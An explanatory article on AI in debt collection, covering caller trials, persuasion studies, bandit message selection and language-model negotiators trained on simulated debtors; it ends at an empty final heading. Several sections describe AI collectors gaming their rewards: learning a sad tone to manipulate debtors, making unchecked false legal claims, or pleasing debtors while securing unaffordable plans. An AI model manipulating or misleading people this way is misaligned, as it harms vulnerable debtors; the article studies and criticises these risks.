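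The AI cost almost nothing per call. After Choi and colleagues subtracted callers' pay, the AI's long-run disadvantage on small debts was no longer statistically significant, but human callers were still the better investment on larger debts. A lender therefore has little financial reason to have a human call someone who owes 200 yuan.

For the small debts, the long-run gap was widest among borrowers with the lowest credit scores. Choi and colleagues suggest that people with high scores mostly need a reminder, which a machine can provide, while people with low scores find it harder to pay and need more persuasion. If so, much of the extra money that human callers collected came from the borrowers most likely to be in financial trouble.

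### The lasting effect of early AI calls

Borrowers who had started with AI calls were also more likely to miss later payments. In the trial, 62.7% of them missed the next monthly payment, compared with 60.4% of those who had dealt only with people. For the twelfth payment after that, the figures were 50.5% and 49.2%. Choi and colleagues interpret this as alienation from the lender.

Choi and colleagues also checked whether any weak start would have the same lasting effect as starting with the AI. Borrowers whose first human call fell on a weekend repaid 1.5 points less on the first day, but the gap was no longer statistically significant after three days. Borrowers who started with inexperienced staff caught up too. However, the AI's first-day shortfall was 8.8 points, far larger than in either of these groups, and Choi and colleagues accept that a human caller as ineffective as the AI might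 have done the same lasting damage.

The later payments are also the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring how debtors fared. Borrowers called by humans missed fewer of their later installments. That is mildly reassuring, because people pushed into handing over money they needed might be expected to miss more. But a borrower can keep up with one lender by borrowing from another or from a parent, and that wouldn't appear in this lender's records. Choi and colleagues had no measure of distress, rent arrears or debts elsewhere.

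A less effective caller can also leave borrowers worse off. The lender reports a default to credit agencies after 90 days, which can make it harder for the borrower to get other loans or book a hotel without a deposit. By then, less of the money owed on small debts had come in when AI handled them than when humans did, so some of the borrowers assigned to AI probably ended up with a bad credit record that they would have avoided if a human had called.

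### Promises to pay and calls to parents

Both kinds of caller tried to get borrowers to promise payment. Choi and colleagues compared the first call that each borrower in the trial answered on day 2:

| First answered call on day 2 | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 28 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Borrower promised to pay | 44.2% | 65.0% |
| Paid the same day after promising | 34.4% | 53.9% |
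| Paid the same day without promising | 21.7% | 27.9% |

People made fewer promises to the AI and were less likely to keep them. After adjusting for the time of the call, a promise to a human was associated with a 25 percentage point higher chance of paying that day, compared with 13 points for a promise to the AI. The AI recorded only promises to pay that day, while human callers also recorded promises to pay by the end of the next day. That difference should have lowered the same-day figure for human callers, which was still the higher of the two.

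The promise itself may not have caused the payments, because borrowers choose whether to promise, and those who do may have been planning to pay already. Human callers also made more call attempts, 6.1 per borrower on day 2 against the AI's 4.8, but differences in how often they called explained only a small part of the gap. Choi and colleagues think breaking a promise to a machine may feel less shameful.

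The human callers also had a reward to maximize, since their pay depended on what they collected, and a caller who obtained a promise to pay could keep the case for another day. One way to raise collections was to phone a borrower's "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues. Before April 2022, the share of calls that went to these contacts by day 4 was 19 percentage points higher for human callers than for the AI. The lender then stopped all such calls before day 5. The human callers' lead over the AI in money collected by day 4 fell from 13.3 points before the change to 9.4 points after it.

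This was in practice an action mask for both human and AI callers. Other things changed over the same period, including the AI, so the drop of about 4 points is only a rough estimate of the contacts' effect. It suggests that some of the human advantage came from involving a borrower's family or workplace, though most of the advantage remained without them.

### Why newer AI callers may do better

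The Chinese results come from a scripted system from 2018, and the data end in 2023. The lender upgraded the system five times during the study, mostly to improve how it recognized and understood speech. The most noticeable improvement raised collections over the first five days by 3 points but left less for human callers to collect on day 6. A language model that composes its own replies is a different kind of caller, and recent persuasion experiments give very different results.

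The most relevant study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants had a text conversation with the AI or a canvasser and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. Neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later, when the researchers offered participants a new £1.

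AI has a smaller advantage in written appeals. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), participants divided a bonus among appeals written by people or language models. On average, donors gave 52.7% of their donations to the AI appeals. An AI may be better able to use its strengths in a conversation than in a single message.

Neither experiment involved debts. Giving away 21p of an unexpected bonus is far easier than finding several hundred yuan for a lender. The participants had also volunteered for a study, while debtors often avoid the phone. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues' other experiments help show which parts of their result might apply to debt collection.

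Those experiments tested whether a text conversation could change people's views on political issues. The AI beat champion debaters, but its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Its advantage seems to have come from making many more factual claims per conversation. A phone call removes much of that advantage, because people can't take in 300 spoken words in a second. An AI collector might therefore do no better than a good human on the phone but much better by text message.

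The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants largely could not tell which claims were false. This is worrying for debt collection because a debtor who is unsure whether a lender can take wages or contact an employer is unlikely to notice a false claim about it. An AI rewarded for repayment is not penalized for making such a claim unless somebody checks the facts.

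Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, whereas the Chinese borrowers could hear that they were talking to a machine. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human staff. When the AI disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI, its success rate fell by 80%. If debtors react the same way, the Chinese system was less effective partly because its voice was obviously artificial. A lender whose AI sounded more natural would then have a financial reason not to disclose it, which would make the AI's influence more covert.

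### Fairness, empathy and shame

Repayment figures reveal little about how the calls feel. Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026), in *AI in Debt Collection*, asked 3,514 people, mostly from eleven European countries, to read the script of a phone call about an unpaid invoice. At random, participants read a version with either a human or an AI assistant, and then rated the call as if they had been the debtor. After adjusting for age, gender and country, the estimated shares who agreed were as follows:

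| Reaction to the call | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The process was fair | 90% | 87% |
| Willing to return the favor, for example with a review | 72% | 69% |
| Trusted the information | 85% | 84% |
| The call was efficient | 89% | 91% |
| Felt judged | 19% | 11% |
| Felt understood | 79% | 75% |

All the differences except the one for trust are statistically significant, but most are small. The efficiency result was partly built into the design, because the human version described a longer wait and more pauses. The largest difference is in feeling judged, and it was larger among older participants.

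Clajus and Stricker work for PAIR Finance, a Berlin collection firm that has an interest in showing that debtors accept AI. The script also favored both callers, because the assistant offered installments, the debtor accepted and the call ended well. Participants didn't need experience of debt collection, and none of them owed the money in the script. Goetze and colleagues measured reactions to an imagined call, so their results can't show whether real calls cause distress or what debtors do afterwards.

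The finding about shame fits the Chinese evidence. If people feel less judged by a machine, they may also feel less bound by a promise to one, and the discomfort that hurts debtors may also make them more likely to repay. A system rewarded only for repayment would then learn to use wording that makes people feel judged. A lender that wanted to identify customers in hardship might prefer wording that makes them feel less judged, since embarrassment is one reason customers don't disclose hardship.

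## Bandit algorithms that choose persuasive messages

The AI callers in China followed a script that people had written. A bandit algorithm can learn which of several messages gets the best response. Researchers have tried this with messages about exercise, pharmacy orders and charities, and a lender could use the same algorithms for payment reminders.

### Thompson sampling in two rounds

Thompson sampling uses random draws to decide when a bandit should try a message other than the one with the best record. For each message, the software keeps a probability distribution over how well the message works, known as a belief. When someone is due a message, the software goes through four steps:

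1. It observes the person's context, such as whether they have paid late before.
2. It draws one random value from its belief about each message for people in that context.
3. It sends the message with the highest draw.
4. It records the result and updates its belief about that message.

When a message has few results, the range of plausible success rates for it is wide, so the software sometimes draws a high value and tries the message again. The range narrows as results accumulate.

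In this invented example, a lender has a plain reminder and a stern warning, and keeps separate records for first-time and repeat late payers. Among first-time late payers, 6 of 10 paid after the reminder and 1 of 2 after the warning. If the software began with no view about either payment rate $\theta$, its belief about each message is a beta distribution:

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(1 + \text{number who paid},\; 1 + \text{number who didn't}).$$

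That gives Beta(7, 5) for the reminder, with an average of 58%, and Beta(2, 2) for the warning, with an average of 50%.

In round one, the software draws 0.55 for the reminder and 0.71 for the warning, so it sends the warning to a first-time late payer. The person doesn't pay, and the distribution for the warning becomes Beta(2, 3), with an average of 40%. In round two, the software draws 0.61 for the reminder and 0.38 for the warning, so it sends the reminder to another first-time late payer. This person pays, and the distribution for the reminder becomes Beta(8, 5), with an average of 62%.

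| | Paid after reminder | Paid after warning | Chance that the next person gets the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 of 10 | 1 of 2 | 38% |
| After round one | 6 of 10 | 1 of 3 | 23% |
| After round two | 7 of 11 | 1 of 3 | 19% |

The warning now has the worse record, but the next first-time late payer still has almost a one in five chance of getting it. With many context variables, keeping a separate record for every combination becomes impractical, so real systems usually estimate the effects with a regression.

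### Exercise messages

In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, Song, Hofer and colleagues (2025) sent people one message a day for four weeks to encourage them to walk more. A bandit algorithm chose among four types of message: tracking one's own activity, the benefits of exercise, the costs of inactivity, and comparison with other people. Each day, participants reported three context variables: their confidence that they would exercise as planned, how likely they were to join others in exercising, and whether they were focused on achieving gains or avoiding losses. The reward was their rating, from 1 to 5, of how acceptable the message was.

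Every day, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five methods. The 54 active participants rated 941 messages.

| Method | Choice of type | Text | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | chance | fixed template | 2.62 |
| Bandit | bandit | fixed template | 2.76 |
| Language model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.79 |
| Language model with ten days of history | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.89 |
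| Bandit and language model | bandit | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.79 |

The bandit on its own did about as well as chance. One reason may be the small amount of data. Another is the formula that Song and colleagues give for the expected rating of message type $a$:

$$\mu_a = X^\top \beta + \gamma_a,$$

where $X$ is the person's context, $\beta$ is a set of weights common to all four types and $\gamma_a$ is the effect of the type. The context adds the same amount to every type's score, so it can't change which one scores highest. As written, this bandit learns which type works best on average and doesn't match types to people.

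Letting the language model write the text raised ratings by about a point. The model's messages were noticeably longer than the templates, which Song and colleagues acknowledge may account for some of the gain. Only 28 people completed matching surveys before and after the study, and their answers showed no clear change in motivation.

Messages about the benefits of exercise received an average rating of 3.74, compared with 2.93 for messages about the harms of inactivity. A bandit rewarded with ratings would therefore learn to avoid warnings, but one rewarded with repayments might not, because people can dislike a message and still act on it.

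### Pharmacy orders

The pharmacy experiments used spending as the reward. In *Adaptive User Journeys in Pharma E-Commerce with Reinforcement Learning*, Fernández del Río, Leong and colleagues (2024) describe three trials on SwipeRx, an app through which pharmacists in Indonesia order stock. Each week, a bandit using Thompson sampling decided whether to send each user a message that began "Pharmacies in your area typically purchase A and B". The pharmacy ordered one of these products often and rarely or never ordered the other through the app. This bandit had separate context weights for sending and not sending, so its choice could depend on the user. A control group outside the bandit got no messages.

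| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the bandit's users who got a message | 26% | 70% |
| Weeks in which most of them got one | 1 of 8 | 8 of 9 |
| Days on which total spending so far differed significantly from the control group's | 0% | 57% |
| Average difference on those days | none | 0.10 standard deviations |
| Messages that led to a purchase of the less familiar product | 18.2% | 22.9% |

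The effect in the second trial was small, and the test used a lenient 90% confidence level. A separate statistical model did show that messages raised spending in both trials.

The bandit learned to send fewer messages in the first trial and more in the second, but much of the second result was due to luck. In the fourth week, a large share of the biggest spenders happened to be in the group that got messages. Their spending made the messages look more effective than they were, so the bandit sent more. In the first trial, it had become more likely to message people the longer they had gone without a message, which helps to prevent fatigue. *Adaptive Behavioral AI* (2024), a shorter paper by the same team, reports that this pattern reversed in the second trial. A lender could have the same problem if several debtors with savings happened to get the stern warning early on. The warning would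 look effective, and the software would send it to more people.

The messages also became somewhat less effective as users got used to them, and users who had been in an earlier trial responded less. The estimated extra spending in a week with a message was one-third lower in trial 3 than in trial 1, although trial 3 also left out more of the big spenders. Standard bandits assume that a message works equally well each time in the same context, which is false when people get used to messages. A lender whose reminders have stopped working may be tempted to add a harsher one.

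In the third trial, some messages kept the same wording but named two products picked at random. They told pharmacists, with no basis, that other pharmacies nearby typically bought these products. These messages raised spending too, and in an average week the bandit sent them to 50% of its users and the personalized ones to 29%. Fernández del Río and colleagues suggest that the random products may have been cheaper, or that pharmacists may not have known the app sold them. A reward based on spending doesn't measure whether the message is true.

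Most of the researchers work for Causal Foundry, which built the system, and one works for SwipeRx. They measured what pharmacies spent but not whether the extra stock sold.

### Ending a sales call early

Sometimes a seller profits most by ending a sales call early. In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025) trained a language model to decide when a salesperson should give up on a call. They used 11,627 calls in which a European telecommunications company offered its mobile customers an electricity contract. Only 5.5% of the calls ended in a sale, and the unsuccessful calls took up 82% of the time.

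The method is not a bandit and needs no experiments on customers. A recording already shows what quitting at any point would have meant: the company would have saved the rest of the call and lost the sale, if there was one. For each past call, Manzoor and colleagues found the quitting time $\tau$ with the highest total reward,

$$R(\tau) = q_\tau - \sum_{t<\tau} c_t .$$

Here $q_\tau$ is 1 if the call reaches a sale and 0 otherwise, and $c_t$ is the number of sales the person could have made elsewhere instead of staying on the line. The average call lasted 195 seconds, so staying another 30 seconds meant losing about 0.055 × 30/195 = 0.0085 of a sale. They trained GPT-4.1 to imitate the best decision given the transcript so far, and tested it on calls it hadn't seen.

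| | Hours on calls | Sales kept | Expected sales after using the saved time for new calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salespeople alone | 128 | 132 | 132 |
| Model can quit at 60 or 90 seconds | 82 | 128 | 175 |
| Model can quit at 30, 60 or 90 seconds | 59 | 110 | about 180 |

Only the slower version preserved "nearly all sales", although the abstract says this of the fastest one. The fastest version lost 22 of the 132 sales, and it produces a net gain only if new calls succeed as often as the old ones. In a campaign six months later, it kept 275 of 405 sales, for an expected gain of 16%. Manzoor and colleagues calculated all these gains from recordings, so nobody yet knows how salespeople would respond to the advice during a call.

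Salespeople tended to wait for "I'm not interested" before quitting a call, but customers said this in the first minute of only 7.4% of failed calls. The model quit on weaker signs, such as a customer asking who was calling.

Customers who don't want the product benefit from a shorter call, but the model ends calls early only because a salesperson's time is expensive. An AI caller costs almost nothing per minute, so the same calculation would provide little reason to end its calls early. Ending calls early could also hurt some debtors. Someone who keeps asking who is calling may be confused rather than unwilling to pay, and may need the explanation or payment plan that the rest of the call would have offered.

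### How much personalization adds

Personalization brings in more than a single message for everyone only if different people have different best messages. If the reminder works better on some people than on others but is still the best choice for all of them, there is nothing to gain. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, measure the gain as

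$$\psi = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,\pi(x))\right] - \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,a)\right],$$

the average reward $r$ from the best personalized policy minus the average reward from the best single action, where $x$ is the person's context.

They applied the test to data from nearly 200,000 online learners who received prompts such as an invitation to make a study plan. Personalizing the prompts changed course completion by an estimated 0.18 percentage points, give or take 0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also found no significant gain from personalizing depression treatment, and a real but small gain for joke recommendations, 0.13 on a scale with a maximum of 5.

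A bandit trial on charities found a larger gain. In *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving*, Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues (2022) showed each participant one of eight charities and asked how "people like you" would feel about a $1,000 donation to it, from −10 to 10. The learned policy's average rating was 5.65, compared with 4.69 for showing everyone Greenpeace. The gain came from the people the policy showed the National Rifle Association, who rated it 4.3 points above Greenpeace. The 125 people it showed Planned Parenthood would have rated Greenpeace 2.1 points higher.

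The choice of charities also mattered. In a pilot, no personalized policy clearly beat showing everyone the Salvation Army, which both liberals and conservatives liked. Athey and colleagues dropped the Salvation Army from the main experiment so that they could illustrate the benefits of targeting. A lender might likewise find that one clear reminder with an offer of a payment plan works about as well as personalized messages.

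A small average gain can also come entirely from the people who can least afford it. In the earlier example with 1,000 debtors, $\psi$ is only 50p per debtor, and all of it comes from warnings that cost the 20 people in hardship twice what the lender gains. A lender that measured $\psi$ first could see how little it would lose by treating everyone the same.

Two trials of repayment texts, both using fixed random assignment rather than a bandit, reported which borrowers responded. *Moral Incentives in Credit Card Debt Repayment* (Bursztyn, Fiorin and colleagues, 2018) tested a text telling customers of an Indonesian bank that it is an injustice when people who can repay their debts fail to do so. The text cut delinquency by 4.4 percentage points from 66%, and it reduced default among the customers with the highest credit risk. *Behavioral Messages and Debt Repayment* (Barboni, Cardenas and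 de Roux, 2022) tested several kinds of text on 7,029 late payers in Colombia. The texts made people 4% less likely to be late, mostly among those with a good credit history.

A bandit given credit scores might therefore learn opposite policies at the two banks. In Indonesia, it could send the moral appeal to the riskiest customers. The wording exempts people who can't pay, but they may still feel accused.

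Credit risk is a rough proxy for hardship, and the bandit trials do not measure hardship any better. The pharmacy trials compared high and low spenders, and the charity trial compared age and political groups. Song and colleagues recorded participants' stress every day, but none of their five methods used it. Their analysis also did not test whether stressed people responded differently to each type of message.

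### Exploration on people who may be hurt

Exploration means sending some people a message other than the one currently estimated to work best. Lenders already send messages they have never tested, and a bandit can expose fewer people to a poor message than a conventional trial would. In the charity experiment, the average rating during the learning phase was 3.4, compared with an estimated 1.9 if every charity had been equally likely.

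Athey and colleagues found in simulations that standard bandits dropped options too quickly to learn the best final policy. They therefore set a minimum chance of showing each charity, which fell slowly and was still about 8% after 1,500 participants. This does little harm when the worst outcome is that someone sees a charity they dislike. But if the same minimum applied to a stern warning, about 80 of every 1,000 people in hardship would receive it, however badly it had worked on earlier recipients in hardship.

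Bandit researchers measure the reward lost to exploration as regret, which is the reward from the best option minus the reward from the one the software chose. If a frightening message collects the most money, sending it adds no regret. The bandit will phase out messages that fail to bring in payments but keep those that get people to pay by hurting them.

The harm also tends to show up later than the reward. The pharmacy bandit received its reward within a week, but a missed rent payment or an expensive new loan may take months to appear, if the lender ever hears of it. If a lender messages 500 people a day and the first signs of harm take 60 days to reach it, it will have sent 30,000 messages by then.

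Testing exposes a larger share of small groups to bad messages. If the software has to try a bad message on 20 debtors of each type before ruling it out, the message reaches about 2% of the 980 people with savings in the earlier example, but all 20 of the people in hardship. Unlike the participants in the exercise study, debtors have not agreed to take part in an experiment, and they can't easily leave.

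For customers in hardship, restricting the options a bandit can test is better than excluding them from every test, which would protect them but stop the lender from learning what helps them. The bandit could compare a payment plan, a temporary pause and a referral to free debt advice, with an action mask ruling out warnings. Since lenders often don't know who is in hardship, they should keep a message out of exploration altogether if it would seriously harm the wrong person.

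## Language models trained to negotiate with simulated debtors

Developers can train a collection system without experimenting on real debtors. One language model plays the collector and another plays the debtor, so a cruel message sent during training harms no real debtor. Simulation also lets researchers work without real collection conversations, most of which they can't access because of privacy rules.

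In *Towards Effective Automatic Debt Collection with Persona Awareness*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe an earlier, simpler agent that adapted to each debtor's persona and raised the recovery rate by 3.31% in a two-month online test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, found that general-purpose language models concede more than human negotiators do, which was a new problem for lenders. Researchers at Zhejiang University and Ant Group, the Chinese company behind Alipay, set out to train a firmer negotiator.

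### Eleven thousand invented debtors

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone is unique*, started with 1,000 real conversations between collectors and debtors at a financial technology company. A language model read the conversations and inferred what each debtor was like. From this material they built DebtBench, a set of 11,000 synthetic debtors, with 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each persona has four parts:

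- background, including the debt, assets, daily income and reason for falling behind;
- personality, including emotions, way of speaking and emotional resilience, whose lowest level is "extremely vulnerable, prone to breakdowns or confrontation";
- understanding of the law, money and credit records, and sense of responsibility;
- a short life story, such as a layoff or a relative's medical bills.

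The rating for legal awareness covers whether the debtor knows how to complain to a regulator or ask for mediation. Without such details, a language model plays a calm, well-informed debtor. But a lender could run the same rating prompts on live chats to find people who need advice or people who are unlikely to complain.

The collector receives only the debtor's name, age, sex, debt and days overdue, and has to learn the rest of the persona by asking. The two sides negotiate a discount of up to 30%, an upfront payment of 5 to 50% of the debt, a deadline of up to 14 days for that payment, and 3 to 24 months to pay the remainder. Every valid agreement therefore requires some money within two weeks. The options don't include a pause in payments or a referral to free debt advice.

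### The training loop

Yang and colleagues trained their collector, DebtGPT, from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The conversation so far is the state, and the next reply is the action. Training goes through four steps:

1. The model writes several candidate replies to the debtor.
2. A second model, the judge, scores them for respect and empathy, transparency, and feasibility. It does this twice, with the order reversed the second time, because such judges can favor a reply for its place in the list. The highest-scoring replies go through.
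3. For each of these, the collector and a simulated debtor play out the rest of the conversation.
4. The software scores the complete conversations and pairs replies that led to better results with replies that led to worse ones. Preference training then makes the better reply in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

The score for a complete conversation $\tau$ is the weighted sum

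$$R(\tau) = w_{\text{aq}}\,R_{\text{aq}}(\tau) + w_{\text{ie}}\,R_{\text{ie}}(\tau).$$

$R_{\text{aq}}$ is agreement quality, or how favorable the terms are to the creditor. $R_{\text{ie}}$ is interaction experience, a language model's rating of the conversation from the debtor's side. Yang and colleagues don't state either weight or the formula for agreement quality, and the weights could easily decide what the model learns. If a firm reply leads to scores of 0.9 for agreement quality and 0.7 for experience, and a lenient reply leads to 0.5 and 0.8, training favors the firm reply unless experience has more than four times the weight of agreement quality.

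Yang and colleagues call this a "foresight reward", but it covers only the rest of the chat, not the months in which the debtor has to pay.

### Did the untrained models concede too much?

In the test, Qwen3-32B played all 1,000 debtors, and 16 models took turns as the collector. The table compares DebtGPT with the model it started from and two commercial models. The average discount was calculated from the published figures.

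| Collector | Reached agreement | Collection rate | Average discount | Upfront payment passed affordability test | Installments passed affordability test | Satisfaction (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 85.5% | 3.9% | 98.4% | 94.8% | 7.02 |
| DebtGPT | 84.1% | 79.5% | 5.4% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 7.29 |
| Qwen3-8B (untrained) | 73.2% | 69.4% | 5.2% | 94.9% | 94.5% | 7.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.5% | 42.4% | 2.7% | 97.9% | 94.7% | 5.65 |

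DebtGPT performed nearly as well as GPT-4o, a much larger model. It reached 109 more agreements than its untrained version, but satisfaction rose by only 0.12 points. The commercial models date from 2024 and 2025, so their rankings are weak evidence of how current models would compare.

The "collection rate" is the share of the debt that simulated debtors agree to pay after the discount, averaged over all conversations, with those that end without agreement counted as zero. Yang and colleagues take the low rates as a sign that most models concede too much, by offering needless discounts or accepting too little upfront. But Claude's rate is low because more than half of its conversations ended without agreement, and its discounts in the others averaged under 3%. DebtGPT's average discount was no smaller than the untrained model's, so its collection rate improved because more debtors agreed,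 though it may also have obtained earlier payments.

A version of DebtGPT that learned from the judge's scores alone, without simulated continuations, clearly conceded too much. Its discounts averaged about 15%, and its collection rate fell to 65%, below that of the untrained model. A lender therefore has good reason to include the agreement in the reward, rather than train a collector only to sound respectful and reasonable.

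Whether a concession is a mistake depends on what happens afterwards. The paper's main example is Leo, who is unemployed and asks for a discount. According to the paper's summary, the untrained model gives him a 20% discount and accepts 15% upfront and the rest over 12 months, though the printed conversation mentions a discount of only 10%. DebtGPT gives no discount and gets 20% upfront and the rest over 12 months. On a debt of 10,000 yuan, before interest, DebtGPT's terms would have Leo owe 2,000 yuan in two weeks instead of 1,200, and then 667 yuan a month instead of 567.

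Yang and colleagues count the second, firmer plan as the better deal. But suppose Leo has a 50% chance of completing it and a 75% chance of completing the lenient plan, and pays nothing if he fails. The lender would then collect an average of 5,000 yuan from the firm plan and 6,000 from the lenient one. These chances are invented, and the true ones could favor the firm plan. The simulation ends when Leo agrees to a plan, so it can't show which plan would bring in more money.

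### A lenient test of affordability

Yang and colleagues test affordability with two formulas, which simplify to

$$U \le 0.85\,(A + I d) \quad\text{and}\quad M \le 0.95 \times 30\,I.$$

$U$ is the upfront payment, $A$ the debtor's assets, $I$ the daily income, $d$ the number of days until the upfront payment is due, and $M$ the monthly installment before interest. Neither formula subtracts rent, food or anything else the debtor has to pay for.

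Kelly, one of the simulated debtors, has 2,500 yuan, earns 180 yuan a day and says that this barely covers rent, utilities, food and transport. An upfront payment of 4,267 yuan within 14 days would pass the first test. An installment of 5,130 yuan a month would pass the second and leave Kelly 270 yuan a month to live on. About 95% of DebtGPT's 841 agreements passed the second test, which is weak evidence that debtors can afford their plans. The remaining agreements, roughly 43, required more than 95% of the debtor's income.

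These formulas play no part in training. Agreement quality measures what the creditor gets, and Yang and colleagues say the experience score covers empathy, respect, transparency and communication. Affordability affects training, at most, through the second step, where the judge considers whether a reply is feasible. Training left the pass rates almost unchanged, so by this measure DebtGPT reached its extra agreements without making plans less affordable. The simulation already contains each debtor's income and assets, and a developer could add living costs and include affordability in the reward.

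### How a debtor can be satisfied with a harmful plan

The satisfaction scores are estimates from DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rather than debtors' own reports. The model rated empathy, respect, transparency and whether the plan took account of what the debtor could afford. Yang and colleagues write that the model is given the persona as well as the conversation, but the prompt they print includes only the conversation. If the debtor never mentions the rent, a model given only that prompt can't take it into account.

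On 200 conversations, about 73% of the model's ratings fell within one standard deviation of those given by five people with experience in finance. This supports using the model as a stand-in for financial professionals reading a transcript, but those professionals may miss things that a debtor in arrears would notice.

The results by type of debtor, averaged across collectors, show how far satisfaction and affordability can separate:

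| Debtor | Share of debtors | Reached agreement | Satisfaction (of 10) | Installments passed affordability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 38% | 52.8% | 6.13 | 97.4% |
| Avoidant | 31% | 65.1% | 6.98 | 95.6% |
| Helpless | 25% | 80.4% | 7.53 | 90.7% |
| Cooperative | 6% | 86.1% | 7.76 | 99.6% |

Helpless debtors agreed readily and got high satisfaction scores, but their installments failed the affordability test more than three times as often as those of confrontational debtors. With GPT-4o as the collector, 98% of helpless debtors reached an agreement, and about one in ten of their plans failed the test. Yang and colleagues don't give this breakdown for DebtGPT. The helpless debtors may have been poorer. If so, a collector that responded to people's means would have offered them easier terms, and the satisfaction scores would not show that the actual collector had failed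 to do this.

A person can leave such a conversation feeling better because the collector was kind, the uncertainty is over, and the first installment is weeks away. Someone who doesn't know that a pause or free debt advice exists can't be disappointed at not getting it. A system whose reward adds the debtor's satisfaction to the creditor's terms can therefore score well by being pleasant while it obtains a plan the debtor can't keep.

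### Choosing an emotional tone

Two related systems use the collector's emotions as moves in a game. In *EmoDebt*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that a debtor's AI agent could fake anger or distress to win concessions from a creditor's agent. Their creditor's agent can use seven tones: happy, surprising, angry, sad, disgusted, fearful and neutral. A table of 49 probabilities determines how likely it is to keep each tone or switch to another.

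The software learns this table by Bayesian optimization. It tries a table in simulated negotiations, records the reward, and uses a statistical model to predict which untried table is most likely to improve on the best result so far. In the words of the paper, a successful negotiation gets a penalty that grows with the repayment time $d$ and the number of rounds $n$:

$$r = -\alpha\, d \log n .$$

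A failed negotiation gets a large fixed penalty. The printed formula divides by $d$, which would reward later repayment and is presumably a mistake. The reward has no term for the debtor's means or feelings.

When GPT-4o-mini collected from GPT-5-mini, the learned table moved from neutral to sad 96% of the time, which Long and colleagues suggest may elicit sympathy. The agreement rate rose from 83.8% to 95.9%, and the average repayment time fell from 10.4 times the creditor's target to 1.4 times. With a 30-day target, that would cut the debtor's time from 312 days to 42. The creditor gains because the debtor has less time to pay, and nobody checked whether the debtor could pay that fast.

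A program that expresses sadness to a simulated debtor harms no one. With a real debtor, the same behavior would meet much of Carroll and colleagues' description of manipulation, because sadness raises the reward, the system uses it systematically, and the debtor can't see why the collector sounds sad. Long and colleagues themselves list emotional manipulation among the risks of deployment. They add that the learned tables are difficult to explain in simple psychological terms, which makes them hard to audit.

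*EQ-Negotiator* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method to help small models that can run on a lender's own computers. The software labels the debtor's emotion, then uses a table based on psychological theory to pick the tone with the highest payoff for the creditor. If at least four of the debtor's last five messages were sad, angry, fearful or disgusted, it also estimates which of four strategic modes suits the situation. One mode is for confronting manipulation and another for calming people in real distress.

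Much depends on which emotion the model first assigns to the debtor. The prompt instructs it to treat "I'm struggling" combined with resistance as anger, not fear. In the payoff table, a sad tone, which the prompts describe as empathetic, is one of the creditor's two best responses to sadness but a poor response to anger. So a debtor who writes "I'm struggling, and I can't pay that by Friday" may get less sympathy than one who writes only "I'm struggling."

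Some of the simulated debtors have instructions to "play the victim" by emphasizing their suffering and helplessness. An honest person in serious trouble would write much the same thing. The researchers know which debtors are pretending because they wrote the instructions, but a lender that reads only the messages doesn't know and could mistake real hardship for a tactic.

The ethical results are somewhat encouraging. GPT-5 counted instances of psychological pressure, manipulative language and false empathy (empathy without real concessions), and all three fell when the models used EQ-Negotiator. For GPT-4o-mini, psychological pressure fell from 0.35 to 0.20 instances per negotiation, and false empathy from 0.75 to 0.65. But both systems negotiated invented business debts of roughly $20,000 to $50,000, so their results may not carry over to a person who is behind on a phone bill.

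### The case for automating the conversation

Yang and colleagues argue that collection now depends on large teams of people, who are expensive, make mistakes and often give customers a poor experience. An automated negotiator could offer every debtor a personal plan at low cost and avoid some legal action. It could also stay equally courteous however many angry people it dealt with in a day. That would be a benefit, given that human collectors in China phoned borrowers' parents until their employer stopped them. The tested models aren't that consistent yet. GPT-4o scored 7.07 for emotional support with helpless debtors and 5.28 with confrontational ones.

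DebtGPT has not dealt with real debtors. Yang and colleagues say that using it with them would need human oversight, regulatory review and safeguards for vulnerable people. They discuss possible misuse by people who train agents to help debtors evade repayment, but not by a lender that sets the weight on the debtor's experience close to zero.

A collector that writes its own messages can also make false statements. One of DebtGPT's nine strategies is to warn of legal action and its effects on credit, employment and assets. A judge that reads only the chat can't verify that the lender could or would take such action. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a Thai voice agent that avoids this problem by speaking only sentences the creditor has approved. The approved list works as an action mask on speech, since the agent can't make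 a threat that isn't on it.

Their agent also has to follow each creditor's required steps in order. Training raised its score from 15 to 40 out of 43 on test scenarios with procedures it had not seen before. The mask doesn't ensure that an approved sentence suits the person who hears it. In a representative procedure, software could check only 8 of the 35 additional rules. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues point out that earlier research on collection dialogues had not tested whether agents followed a legally required sequence.

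### What simulated debtors cannot show

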